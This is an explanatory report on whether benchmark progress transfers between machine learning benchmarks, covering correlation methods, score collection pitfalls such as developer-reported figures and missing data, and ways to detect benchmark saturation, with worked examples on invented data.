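# Diminishing returns on benchmarks: testing whether progress on one still predicts progress on another

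## What it means for progress on one benchmark to transfer to another

A benchmark in machine learning is a shared test with a fixed set of problems, known answers, a scoring rule, and usually a public ranking of models. Researchers have used benchmarks since the 1980s to decide whether a new method beats the old ones. The best known is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that a model has to sort into 1,000 classes. Few people need labels for those particular photographs, but the score matters because people expect a model that improves on ImageNet to improve on other images too. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer can change over the years. Below, A is the benchmark on which someone has observed progress, and B is the benchmark on which they expect to see it as well.

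Forecasters, buyers and lawmakers all rely on that expectation. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into a single score, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a jump in the index as a sign that the AI company Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. NIST, the US standards agency, lists procurement among the decisions that benchmark evaluation reports inform. Under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the benchmarks that help identify models with systemic risk "should be strong predictors" of capability and of that risk. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying such models by condensing scores on existing benchmarks into a few numbers. Yet the *International AI Safety Report*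 (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

### Learning problems, tasks and validity

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on how machine learning evaluations go wrong. The paper defines a *learning problem* as a dataset of inputs and correct outputs together with a metric for scoring solutions. ImageNet with top-1 accuracy (the share of images on which the model's first guess matches the label) is one learning problem. ImageNet with top-5 accuracy, which gives the model five guesses, is another, even though the images are the same.

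A *task* is abstract. For example, "classify images" is a task that contains narrower ones, such as "classify animals" and "tell dogs from cats". Many learning problems can represent the same task. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, is one of many that represent image classification. A *benchmark* is a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task.

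Nobody can score a model on a task directly. To find out whether gains on ImageNet are gains in image classification, one has to look at CIFAR-10 and other learning problems, then argue that together they cover the task. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) separates these two steps. The first, *extrapolation*, goes from one benchmark to others and relies mostly on data. The second, *conceptualization*, goes from benchmarks to the task and relies mostly on argument about whether the classes, images and metric capture what the task involves. Comparing two benchmarks is a form of extrapolation, so they could agree perfectly and still both fail to capture the task.

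Scores must first be sound on their own learning problem, a property called *internal validity*, and Liao and colleagues list many ways to lose it. BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, can vary by as much as 1.8 points depending on settings that papers often leave unstated, while the top two systems on one translation leaderboard were 0.14 points apart. A tenth of the test images in CIFAR-100, a companion dataset to CIFAR-10, had duplicates in the training set, and scores fell by up to 14% in relative terms once researchers removed the duplicates. Years of tuning models against the same public test sets caused less overfitting than widely feared, with little or none on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and several others. Complaints about the statistics persist, and NIST warns in *AI 800-3* that common ways of analyzing benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance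 or fail to quantify uncertainty.

*External validity* is how much a sound score indicates about performance on other problems. For example, some classifiers trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays learned to spot chest drains, which are used to treat the condition and appeared in most of the training images that showed it. Their accuracy on the dataset was real, but the models were much less useful for new patients, who had no drain yet. Performance dropped by over 20% on clinically relevant images once researchers filtered out those with drains.

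Internal validity comes first in practice because, on a plot, a poorly measured benchmark B can look much like one that is unrelated to benchmark A.

### One method's advantage and a whole field's progress

"Transfer" can mean two things. The first is *algorithm transfer*, where a method that beats a baseline on benchmark A also beats it on benchmark B. For example, ResNets beat the older VGG networks on ImageNet by adding residual connections, which skip some layers and make deeper networks trainable. ResNets also beat VGG on CIFAR-10, so their advantage transferred.

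In this report, *transfer of progress* means the correlation between improvement on A and improvement on B across all models. Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022) call this learning problem transfer in *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, and describe it as the trajectory of all models on A compared with the full history of those same models adapted to B. In image classification, researchers commonly adapt a model by retraining or fine-tuning it on B's own training data, so what transfers is a recipe or a set of learned features. A language model can often be tested on both benchmarks without being adapted.

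One kind of transfer can occur without the other. Residual connections could help everywhere, while ten later refinements work only because of quirks of ImageNet. Evidence for one kind is easily mistaken for evidence of the other, and the 2022 paper arguably makes this mistake. It cites the transformer, which researchers first tested on machine translation and later used for reinforcement learning, as a case of strong learning problem transfer between the two fields. But by the paper's own definitions, one architecture's success is evidence of algorithm transfer.

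Individual papers seldom have enough data to settle the broader claim, because measuring whether progress transfers requires scores on both A and B for many models, old and new. In a random sample of 103 benchmarking papers, Liao and colleagues found an average of 4.1 datasets per paper, and more than 65% used three or fewer.

### Reading a scatter plot

The natural first step with such scores is a scatter plot. Each model is a dot, with its score on A on the horizontal axis and its score on B on the vertical axis. Here are five invented models whose scores on the two benchmarks are closely correlated.

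| Model | Score on A | Score on B | B according to the line | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 50 | 41 | 40 | +1 |
| Q | 60 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| R | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| S | 80 | 69 | 70 | −1 |
| T | 90 | 81 | 80 | +1 |

The line in the fourth column is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the dots. Here it is B = A − 10. Its *slope* is 1, so a model with one more point on A has, on average, one more point on B. If the slope were 0.25, a model would need four more points on A to have, on average, one more point on B. A *residual* is the vertical distance from a dot to the line, which shows how much better or worse a model does on B than the line predicts from its A score.

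The *Pearson correlation* measures how tightly the dots hug a straight line. For scores a and b with averages ā and b̄, it is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²).

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means that every dot lies on one rising line, however steep or shallow, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. In the table, r is 0.998. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in B that the line accounts for.

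A *rank correlation* compares the order of the models, not their scores. Spearman's version is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)), where k is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's place on A and its place on B. Kendall's version, τ, is the share of model pairs that A and B put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both equal 1 in the table, but its five invented models only illustrate how to read these numbers. Rank correlations are unreliable in small samples. *BOCoDe* (2026), a comparison of optimization methods across different kinds of problem, ranks at most six methods at a time and treats its rank correlations as trends rather than proof.

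*BioBench* (2025) compares ImageNet with nine scientific image tasks over 46 vision models. R² is 0.34 (r ≈ 0.58), and the rank correlation is 0.55. In a pair of models, the model with the higher ImageNet score does worse on the scientific tasks about 22% of the time, which fits Kendall's way of counting pairs, (1 − 0.55)/2. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation falls to 0.42 and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises to 30%. *BioBench* interprets this as a widening mismatch at the frontier. Some of it may be, but correlations also tend to fall when the compared models differ less from one another, even if the underlying relation is unchanged. This is called range restriction, and excluding models below 75% makes this more likely.

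Models often keep their ranking on a new test even when their scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order held. Even on an easier version of the new test set, the thirteen best models in the tables of *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) each lost 0.5 to 1.0 points of top-5 accuracy, and none moved by more than one place. A stable order may be enough for someone choosing between two models, but a regulator who sets a threshold at a particular score needs the score itself to carry over, which is a much stronger requirement.

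### Three pictures of transfer

Liao and colleagues draw three scatter plots of benchmark A against benchmark B. In one, the points keep rising together, which indicates lasting transfer, and their example is ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *ImageNot* (2024) extends the finding to a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, this dataset consists of noisy web-crawl data and matches ImageNet only in size, yet the key architectures of the ImageNet era rank in the same order when trained on it from scratch. This is some evidence against the intuition, which Liao and colleagues share, that transfer should weaken as two learning problems grow less alike.

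Scores on two benchmarks can also be uncorrelated, as they nearly are for ImageNet and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Training first on ImageNet does help a model read X-rays, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy aren't likely to do better on CheXpert than models with lower accuracy. So training on one benchmark's data can help a model on another even when progress on the first doesn't predict progress on the second.

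In the remaining plot, B rises with A for a while and then levels off. The paper calls this "diminishing returns", but the caption describes a plateau in progress, while the text describes a correlation that weakens over time. In the 2022 paper, Liao and colleagues equate the two. But a plateau can occur without a fall in the correlation, and vice versa. It is safer to use "diminishing returns" for both possibilities: over time, further gains on A bring smaller gains on B, or they predict B less well. A fall in the correlation, whatever its cause, is called *decorrelation*.

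### Three events that are easy to confuse

If someone reports that A "has stopped paying off", at least three different things could have happened. The tables below use invented data and list models in order of release, oldest on the left.

**A itself flattens.**

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on A | 50 | 70 | 78 | 80 | 81 |
| Score on B | 40 | 60 | 68 | 70 | 71 |

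Suppose the frontier score on A, the best that any model has reached by a given date, gains 20 points, then 8, 2 and 1, and the frontier score on B does the same. Plotted against each other, the five pairs of scores lie on the line B = A − 10, so the slope and the correlation are both 1. A one-point gain on A comes with a one-point gain on B throughout, although a plot of B over time flattens and may make the link seem weaker. The slowdown could be saturation, with scores near A's ceiling, or stagnation well below it. Neither is evidence of diminishing returns from A to B.

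**B flattens while A rises.**

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Score on B | 40 | 52 | 60 | 63 | 65 |

Now successive 10-point gains on A come with gains of 12, 8, 3 and 2 points on B. The slope of B against A falls from 1.0 over the three oldest models to 0.25 over the three newest, but the Pearson correlation is 0.99 in both groups. Over all five models, the Pearson correlation is 0.94 and the rank correlation is 1, so a test based only on correlations would miss the decline.

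The residuals do show the bend. Against a single straight line fitted to all five points, they are −3.8, +2.1, +4.0, +0.9 and −3.2, so the points fall below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, as expected when a curve flattens. But a weaker link between the benchmarks may not be the cause. If 35% of B's answer key were wrong, a flawless model would score 65, and the curve would flatten as scores approached that limit.

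**The scatter grows.**

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Score on B | 40 | 51 | 50 | 87 | 72 |

The best straight line is again B = A − 10, so on average a one-point gain on A still comes with a one-point gain on B. But the residuals are 0 and +1 for the two oldest models and −10, +17 and −8 for the newer ones. Over all five models, the Pearson correlation is 0.83 and Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8. Among the three newest, the slope is 1.1 and the Pearson correlation only 0.59, nearly the reverse of the plateau, where the slope collapsed and the correlation held. This scatter would be tolerable for forecasting the average of the field, but A scores would be a poor basis for buying a single model, since the leader on A scores 15 points lower on B than the runner-up on A does.

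## Collecting scores that can be compared over time

A scatter plot of A against B needs a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and a release date for every row. Real tables of this kind are mostly blank. For a study of AI prices, *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) gathered 4,605 published scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. They fill 3,796 of about 50,000 possible cells, or less than 8%. The choice of which scores, models and benchmarks to keep can make the relation between A and B appear to change when it hasn't, or hide a real change.

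### Whose scores

A score depends partly on the *harness*, the software that puts the questions to a model and grades the answers. Scores can come from an evaluator who runs every model through the same harness, or from the figures developers publish at release. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started its Open LLM Leaderboard because its staff couldn't reproduce published results. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, many of those results came from setups chosen to make the model look better.

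Reported and independent scores for the same model have differed by 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed but could not trace the cause. In a later essay, it finds that developers' scores on this benchmark now match those from independent runs.

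The problem is worse on tests where the model acts as an agent, because the harness then includes a *scaffold*, which supplies the prompts and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure.

If such differences are random, they add scatter and lower the correlation between A and B. Systematic differences are more dangerous because they can make scores on B seem to keep rising with scores on A for longer than they did. This will happen if, for example, the old models' scores on B come from independent runs and the new models' scores come from developers who tuned their scaffolds.

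A shared harness removes this problem but can itself make scores on the two benchmarks agree. Epoch measured Yi-34B-Chat at 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model put its answers in the wrong format. If the same formatting error lowers its score on B, the two scores agree partly because of how the harness parses answers.

Evaluators also change their own methods. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, raised the time limit for grading SciCode, a scientific coding test, from 60 to 300 seconds in September 2026 because slow but correct programs had been failing. It regraded the test as a new version. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer grading models in August, scores rose slightly. Comparing scores from before and after such a change will overstate how much models have improved.

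### Which models, and how many rows for each

A table of every available model can show whether scores on A and B generally rise together. A table of frontier models is closer to what forecasters and regulators care about, but those models have similar scores, and this range restriction lowers the correlation. Selecting models by their scores on A adds another bias, because record holders on A have usually had some luck on that benchmark. On average, they will do a little worse on B than the line fitted to all models predicts.

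Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so their rankings are more likely to differ from one test to another. A lower correlation for Fiction.liveBench would therefore be weak evidence that it measures something different.

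Many recent models also have several reasoning settings that control how long they reason. If each setting gets its own row, a model with five settings counts five times. Using one row per model avoids this but requires choosing which score to use. Epoch's index uses the highest score on each benchmark across settings. This captures the upper end of what a model can do, but the A and B scores in one row may come from different settings. The highest of several noisy results also tends to be too high, especially for models with many settings.

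*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a study of one leaderboard, keeps a separate row for each setting of a model, then repeats the analysis with only each model's best overall setting. One of the study's pre-specified tests fails when all settings are included but passes when only the best ones are.

### A fixed or a renewed set of benchmarks

Using a fixed set of benchmarks keeps scores comparable over time, but models eventually saturate them, and replacing them breaks the series. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had removed or revised all ten benchmarks that were in its index in January. It removed GPQA Diamond in September because models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Stanford HAI (2026) reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. That leaves less time to collect scores on both A and B for the same models.

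Values from different versions of the index can't go in the same column. When the January version came out, VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version, though the models had not become worse. It is safer to collect scores on individual benchmarks and record each benchmark's version number.

A renewed set of benchmarks needs some that link old models to new ones. For the price index, Zhu accepts a benchmark as a link if it has at least ten scores for models from each side of 1 July 2024 and the later models' scores still have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Ten of the 64 benchmarks qualify. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on those ten and 19% on the rest, so the link between the eras depends heavily on figures that developers chose to publish.

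### Why missing scores are not random

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, were once standard in every release. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found neither score in the reports for four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The published scores for Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, are 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, so it would lead on both in a table built from these reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it scores 11.2 with tools, against 64.7 for Claude Opus 5. A plot of MMLU against Humanity's Last Exam would therefore lack the models that do best on the harder test.

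Saturation probably explains these blanks, but Agarwal and Jain warn that a blank can also mean nobody ran the test or the developer kept the result private. Claude Opus 5 has the highest score in their survey on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, yet Anthropic publishes no score for the model on three other coding benchmarks in the same comparison.

Conversely, old models often lack scores on new benchmarks. Evaluators have little reason to spend money testing a model that few people still use, and sometimes they can't access it. Epoch, for example, has no runs of its own for PaLM or Gopher. So A may have scores mostly for old models and B mostly for new ones, and only a narrow range of models in between may have both.

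What this does to the result depends on why the scores are missing. Take eight invented models, two at each of four scores on A:

| Score on A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on B | 35 and 45 | 45 and 55 | 55 and 65 | 65 and 75 |

With all eight models, the slope of B against A is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.91. If developers stop reporting A once a model passes 65, the four remaining models still give a slope of 1, but the correlation falls to 0.71. If developers hide every B score below 50, five models remain and the slope falls to 0.79. Omitting scores based only on A therefore lowers the correlation, while omitting them based on B can also change the slope.

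Developers have hidden weak scores. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that a few developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

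The variant on the leaderboard was not always the publicly available one, so an Arena score and a score on B could belong to different models with the same name. The organizers had also removed 205 of 243 public models without notice, but officially listed only 47 removals. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models in the Arena.

### What complete scores cost

Zhu's leaderboard study shows that a large table can shrink quickly. The study starts from a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard made on 6 July 2026. Each row is a *configuration*, meaning one model at one reasoning setting.

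| Requirement | Rows left |
| --- | --- |
| Any configuration on the leaderboard | 548 |
| Scores on at least 8 of 13 well-covered benchmarks | 421 |
| Scores on three sparsely covered tests of professional work | 103 |
| Scores on all 12 benchmarks in the analysis | 96 |
| One row per model | 89 |

Most of the loss comes from GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking. Each has scores for only 112 to 121 configurations, while GPQA Diamond has 513. Artificial Analysis had introduced or rebuilt all three in June, the month before the copy was made, which probably explains the gap. By September it had replaced two of them in its index. The 96 complete rows are the frontier configurations that someone had run on the new tests, and Zhu limits the conclusions to them.

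Because the gaps in the scores follow a pattern, Zhu does not fill them with estimates, a practice called imputation. Imputation would also make a test of transfer circular, since it would estimate missing scores on B from B's past relation to A, which is the relation being tested.

Two benchmarks can be compared using any models that have scores on both, even if those models lack scores on other benchmarks. Of the 421 configurations, 413 have scores on both GPQA Diamond and τ²-Bench, an older test of customer-service agents, but only 112 have scores on both GPQA Diamond and τ²-Bench's successor, τ³-Banking. It is best to set a minimum overlap before looking at the scores. Epoch's comparison of benchmarks accepts as few as five shared models. With so few models and no ties, two unrelated benchmarks will show a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Zhu requires at least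 60 scores per benchmark, and checked that minimum using only the number of scores, not their values.

### Models from one family

Even 96 complete rows are not 96 independent observations. Two settings of one model share the same weights, and successive models from one developer often share data and training methods. If a developer's approach suits B, its models will all sit above the line.

A common approximation for the effective number of observations is

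n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)c),

where n is the number of rows, m the number of rows per family, and c the correlation between residuals within a family. With 96 rows in 12 families of eight and c = 0.5, the result is about 21. The formula is meant for averages, so for slopes and correlations it is only a rough guide.

A better approach is to resample whole families, a version of the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data:

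1. Assign every row to a family.
2. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table.
3. Include all the rows of each family drawn, twice if it came up twice.
4. Recalculate the slope or correlation.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Zhu resamples single configurations and then, as a check, single models. The check removes the duplicate settings but still treats sister models as independent. Resampling by family is stricter, but with only a dozen families, even the resulting interval tends to be too narrow. It also helps to leave out each family in turn to see whether the result depends on one of them.

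A model's developer is a reasonable first guess at its family, but that guess can be wrong. As Agarwal and Jain note, the Indian company Avataar AI made its video model Varya by distilling Alibaba's Wan 2.2, which means training a new model to imitate it. Varya therefore belongs with Alibaba's models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, many entries are adaptations of the same few models, and some are merges that combine the weights of several. A copy of the leaderboard's table on Hugging Face has a column that marks merges, so they are easy to leave out.

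### Choosing a source

Three public sources cover most of what an analysis of language models needs.

| | Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub | Artificial Analysis | Open LLM Leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Mainly leading releases; 264 in Epoch's index | 548 configurations in July 2026 | Over 11,000 open models |
| Benchmarks | 59 in Epoch's index | 9 in the current index, others reported separately | 6 in the second version |
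| Harness | Own runs for 13 benchmarks, outside leaderboards for 32, developers' figures for 14 | Own runs under standard settings | Own runs with EleutherAI's public harness |
| Dates | Hub since November 2024; index covers models from 2023 on | Index since January 2024 | 2023 to March 2025 |

Epoch AI (2024) built the hub to track leading models, and it is the best of the three for comparisons over long periods. Because its sources are so mixed, it usefully records where each score came from. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick, and relies on its own runs and independent leaderboards to offset this. But it lists MMLU among the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores, so this safeguard is weakest for MMLU, where the missing scores are most obvious. Epoch's index is also a poor choice for A if it includes B, because the two will then correlate partly due to that overlap.

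Artificial Analysis is better for comparing recent models under equal conditions, as long as both benchmarks stayed in use for long enough. The Open LLM Leaderboard has by far the most models, and its second version used the same six benchmarks throughout. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds about 7,260 rows from the first version, and Hugging Face lists about 4,580 for the second, which began in June 2024. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* describes the second version's harness and tests. However, the leaderboard leaves out closed models and ends in March 2025, when burtenshaw announced its retirement on Hugging Face. It is useful for studying how two benchmarks were related in the past, but not for checking whether that relation still holds.

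### What to record before any analysis

- The download date, with a saved copy of the raw table, since evaluators regrade old models and Epoch's index values shift when it adds new data.
- For each score, who ran the test, the versions of the benchmark and harness, the reasoning setting and the number of runs.
- For each model, its exact name, release date and family.
- The rules for including models and benchmarks, for choosing among duplicate rows, and for the minimum overlap between A and B.
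- How many models have a score on A only, on B only and on both, with the range of release dates in each group.
- The reason for each missing score, or "unknown" where nobody has given one.

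## Checking whether a benchmark has stopped separating models

Scores on benchmarks A and B may move together for years and then show almost no correlation among the newest models. This can happen because the underlying abilities have diverged, or because one benchmark no longer separates the models. If the newest models all score between 98% and 99% on B, for example, most of the remaining differences on B are due to luck, which is unrelated to scores on A. The lost correlation is then no evidence about abilities, so the first step is to check whether each benchmark still separates the models being compared.

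The effect can be large. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between models rather than measurement error. If A has no measurement error, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of B's reliability. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the models' true scores on B have a standard deviation of 5 points, B's reliability is 25/(25 + 3.2) = 0.89, and a perfect relation produces an observed correlation of about 0.94. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1 point, reliability falls to 0.24 and the observed correlation to about 0.49. When the true relation is less than perfect, range restriction lowers the observed correlation further.

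Either benchmark can stop separating the newest models. If B does, their dots form a flat band on the scatter plot, which looks just like a plateau in transfer. If A does, the dots form a vertical stack. The check therefore has to cover both benchmarks and use the models from the period under study, because a benchmark that no longer separates the newest models may still separate a broad mix of old and new ones well.

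### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but not near the highest level, the benchmark has *stagnated*. The definition doesn't mention human performance. Many tests lack a sound human baseline, and models can pass the human level while still differing clearly from one another.

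On MATH-500, the five best models in the study score between 98.2% and 99.2%, so the test is saturated. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, the top five score about 79%, within 1.09 points of one another. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the LiveBench result as stagnation.

A saturated benchmark is of little further use as B, but scores on a stagnated one may start rising again when a new kind of model arrives, and their correlation with A may return. It is often hard to tell saturation from stagnation because few benchmarks come with good estimates of either the noise in their scores or the highest attainable score.

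### The saturation index, step by step

The study turns the first condition into a number between 0 and 1:

1. Take the scores of the best and the fifth-best model, s₁ and s₅, as fractions.
2. Replace the number of test items, n, with an effective test size, n_eff = n^α. The default for α is 0.5.
3. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the two scores: SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff).
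4. Divide the gap by this standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
5. The saturation index is exp(−R²).

If the two scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 at R = 1 and 0.02 at R = 2. The study labels index values of 0.9 and above "very high", 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low", and anything smaller "very low".

The second step is unusual because the textbook formula uses n itself, which corresponds to α = 1. With the default α = 0.5, a test of 500 questions counts as if it had only 22. Akhtar and colleagues do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would have such small standard errors that the index would hardly ever flag them. The default is therefore a compromise for comparing tests of very different sizes, not an estimate of how noisy any of them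 is.

The choice matters a great deal. Here is the calculation for a benchmark of 500 items on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 76%:

| α | Effective test size | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 58.5 points | 0.07 | 0.995 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 12.4 points | 0.32 | 0.90 | Very high |
| 1 | 500 | 2.6 points | 1.53 | 0.10 | Low |

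The study's sensitivity check shows the same thing on a larger scale. Moving from α = 0.5 to α = 1 leaves the order of the 60 benchmarks largely intact (a Spearman correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of them (18.3%) keep their label. With α = 0, the correlation is 0.88 and 23.3% keep their label. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth gives a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% keep their label. Akhtar and colleagues note that most benchmarks move only to a neighboring label, and they consider the index stable for ranking benchmarks. That seems fair for the ranking, but the labels are much less stable. Even MATH-500's index drops from 0.92 to 0.14 with α = 1, while LiveBench's drops only from 0.99 to 0.70.

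The invented benchmark is rated "low" at α = 1, but its R of 1.53 is still below 1.96, the usual threshold for telling two scores apart with 95% confidence, so the rating doesn't show that the benchmark is healthy. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of about 0.02, which means most of the "low" range covers benchmarks whose first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable. Even 1.96 is too lenient here, because the comparison picks out the extremes of a group. Five equally good models with independent errors would have an average R of about 1.64, and R would exceed 2.7 about 5% of the time. At α = 1, noise alone therefore typically produces an index of around 0.07.

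To judge a single benchmark, it is therefore better to calculate R with the full test size and check whether R exceeds 2.7. The index is more useful for sorting a long list of benchmarks.

Per-question results allow a still more precise comparison. The formula treats the two models' errors as independent, but the models answered the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If only the best model solves 40 of the 500 questions, only the fifth-best solves another 20, and both succeed or both fail on the other 440, the gap is still 4 points. But it is now 20/√60 ≈ 2.6 standard errors, which is enough to separate two models picked in advance.

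### Clustering is not closeness to a ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the index doesn't measure how far the best model is from the actual ceiling. A high index shows that the top scores are close together, whether at 99% or at 40%, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) scores 158 benchmarks separately on discrimination and anti-saturation, using the technical reports of 117 models from 2025 to April 2026. The discrimination score combines the share of model pairs with clearly different results and the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The anti-saturation score mostly measures how far the average result, weighted toward stronger models, is below the maximum. A fifth of this score comes from extending the recent trend by 30 days.

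| Benchmark | What it tests | Discrimination | Anti-saturation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer-service agents | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| ZeroBench | Very hard questions about images | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 0.39 | 0.09 |

τ²-Bench Telecom spreads models out widely but has little room left at the top. It could serve as B in a comparison of all models, and would be a poor choice for the frontier alone. GSM8K scores badly on both counts.

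The discrimination score has its own weakness, which is that its threshold ignores measurement error. Two models count as clearly different if their gap exceeds 2% of the range of observed scores. If all the scores were within one point of one another, a gap of 0.03 points would be enough. HumanEval, an old coding test, gets a perfect discrimination score with just four models.

### How common the problem is

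Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 have an index of 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above. The study describes these 29 as saturated, but a high index means only that a benchmark's top scores cluster, as measured at one setting of α.

The study also looks for properties that go with a high index, and it stresses age most. The share of benchmarks at 0.7 or above is 42.9% among those released within the past 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, and the average index rises from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend is not statistically significant, but age and test size have the most consistent effects in a regression on all the properties together, so age probably does matter. It is at least as interesting that more than four in ten of the newest benchmarks had already lost much of their power to separate the best models.

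Larger tests have a lower index partly because the formula includes test size. The same scores of 80% and 76% give an index of 0.90 on 500 items, 0.72 on 5,000 and 0.35 on 50,000. The regression would therefore have shown some effect of size even if size had no influence on how scores evolve. The advice to build larger tests is still sound, because they measure more precisely.

The evidence on private test sets is much weaker than the study's conclusions suggest. According to its abstract, keeping test data private doesn't protect a benchmark, but only four of the 60 benchmarks are private. Even if none of those four had reached 0.7, four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would also all be below 0.7 about 6% of the time. A simple count therefore could not have shown a protective effect at the usual 5% level, however strong the effect.

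The comparison of answer formats is better supported. The 28 benchmarks with multiple-choice or similar formats do about as well as the 31 with free-form answers, and the two groups are of similar age. Benchmarks in several languages are 16 months younger on average than English-only ones, which may be why they look more durable.

Expert-written benchmarks had a lower index than others of comparable age, and the study gives ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle tests, as an example of lasting resistance to saturation. That example is already out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports scores of 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 90.4% on the second by July 2026.

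### The shapes of benchmark histories

We need the history of a benchmark's frontier score to tell whether progress on it has stopped or only paused, because a single snapshot of the top five can't show the difference. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) contains the largest collection of such histories, with results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only about half of these had results from three or more points in time.

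The researchers sorted the histories by shape using a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that places similar curves near each other. They included only histories with at least five record scores over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks (some benchmarks report several metrics).

| Shape | Curves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady rise | 460 (43%) | ImageNet |
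| Early rise, then levelling off | 378 (35%) | UCF101, which tests recognition of human actions in video |
| Long flat stretch, then a jump | 241 (22%) | PROTEINS, which tests classification of protein structures |

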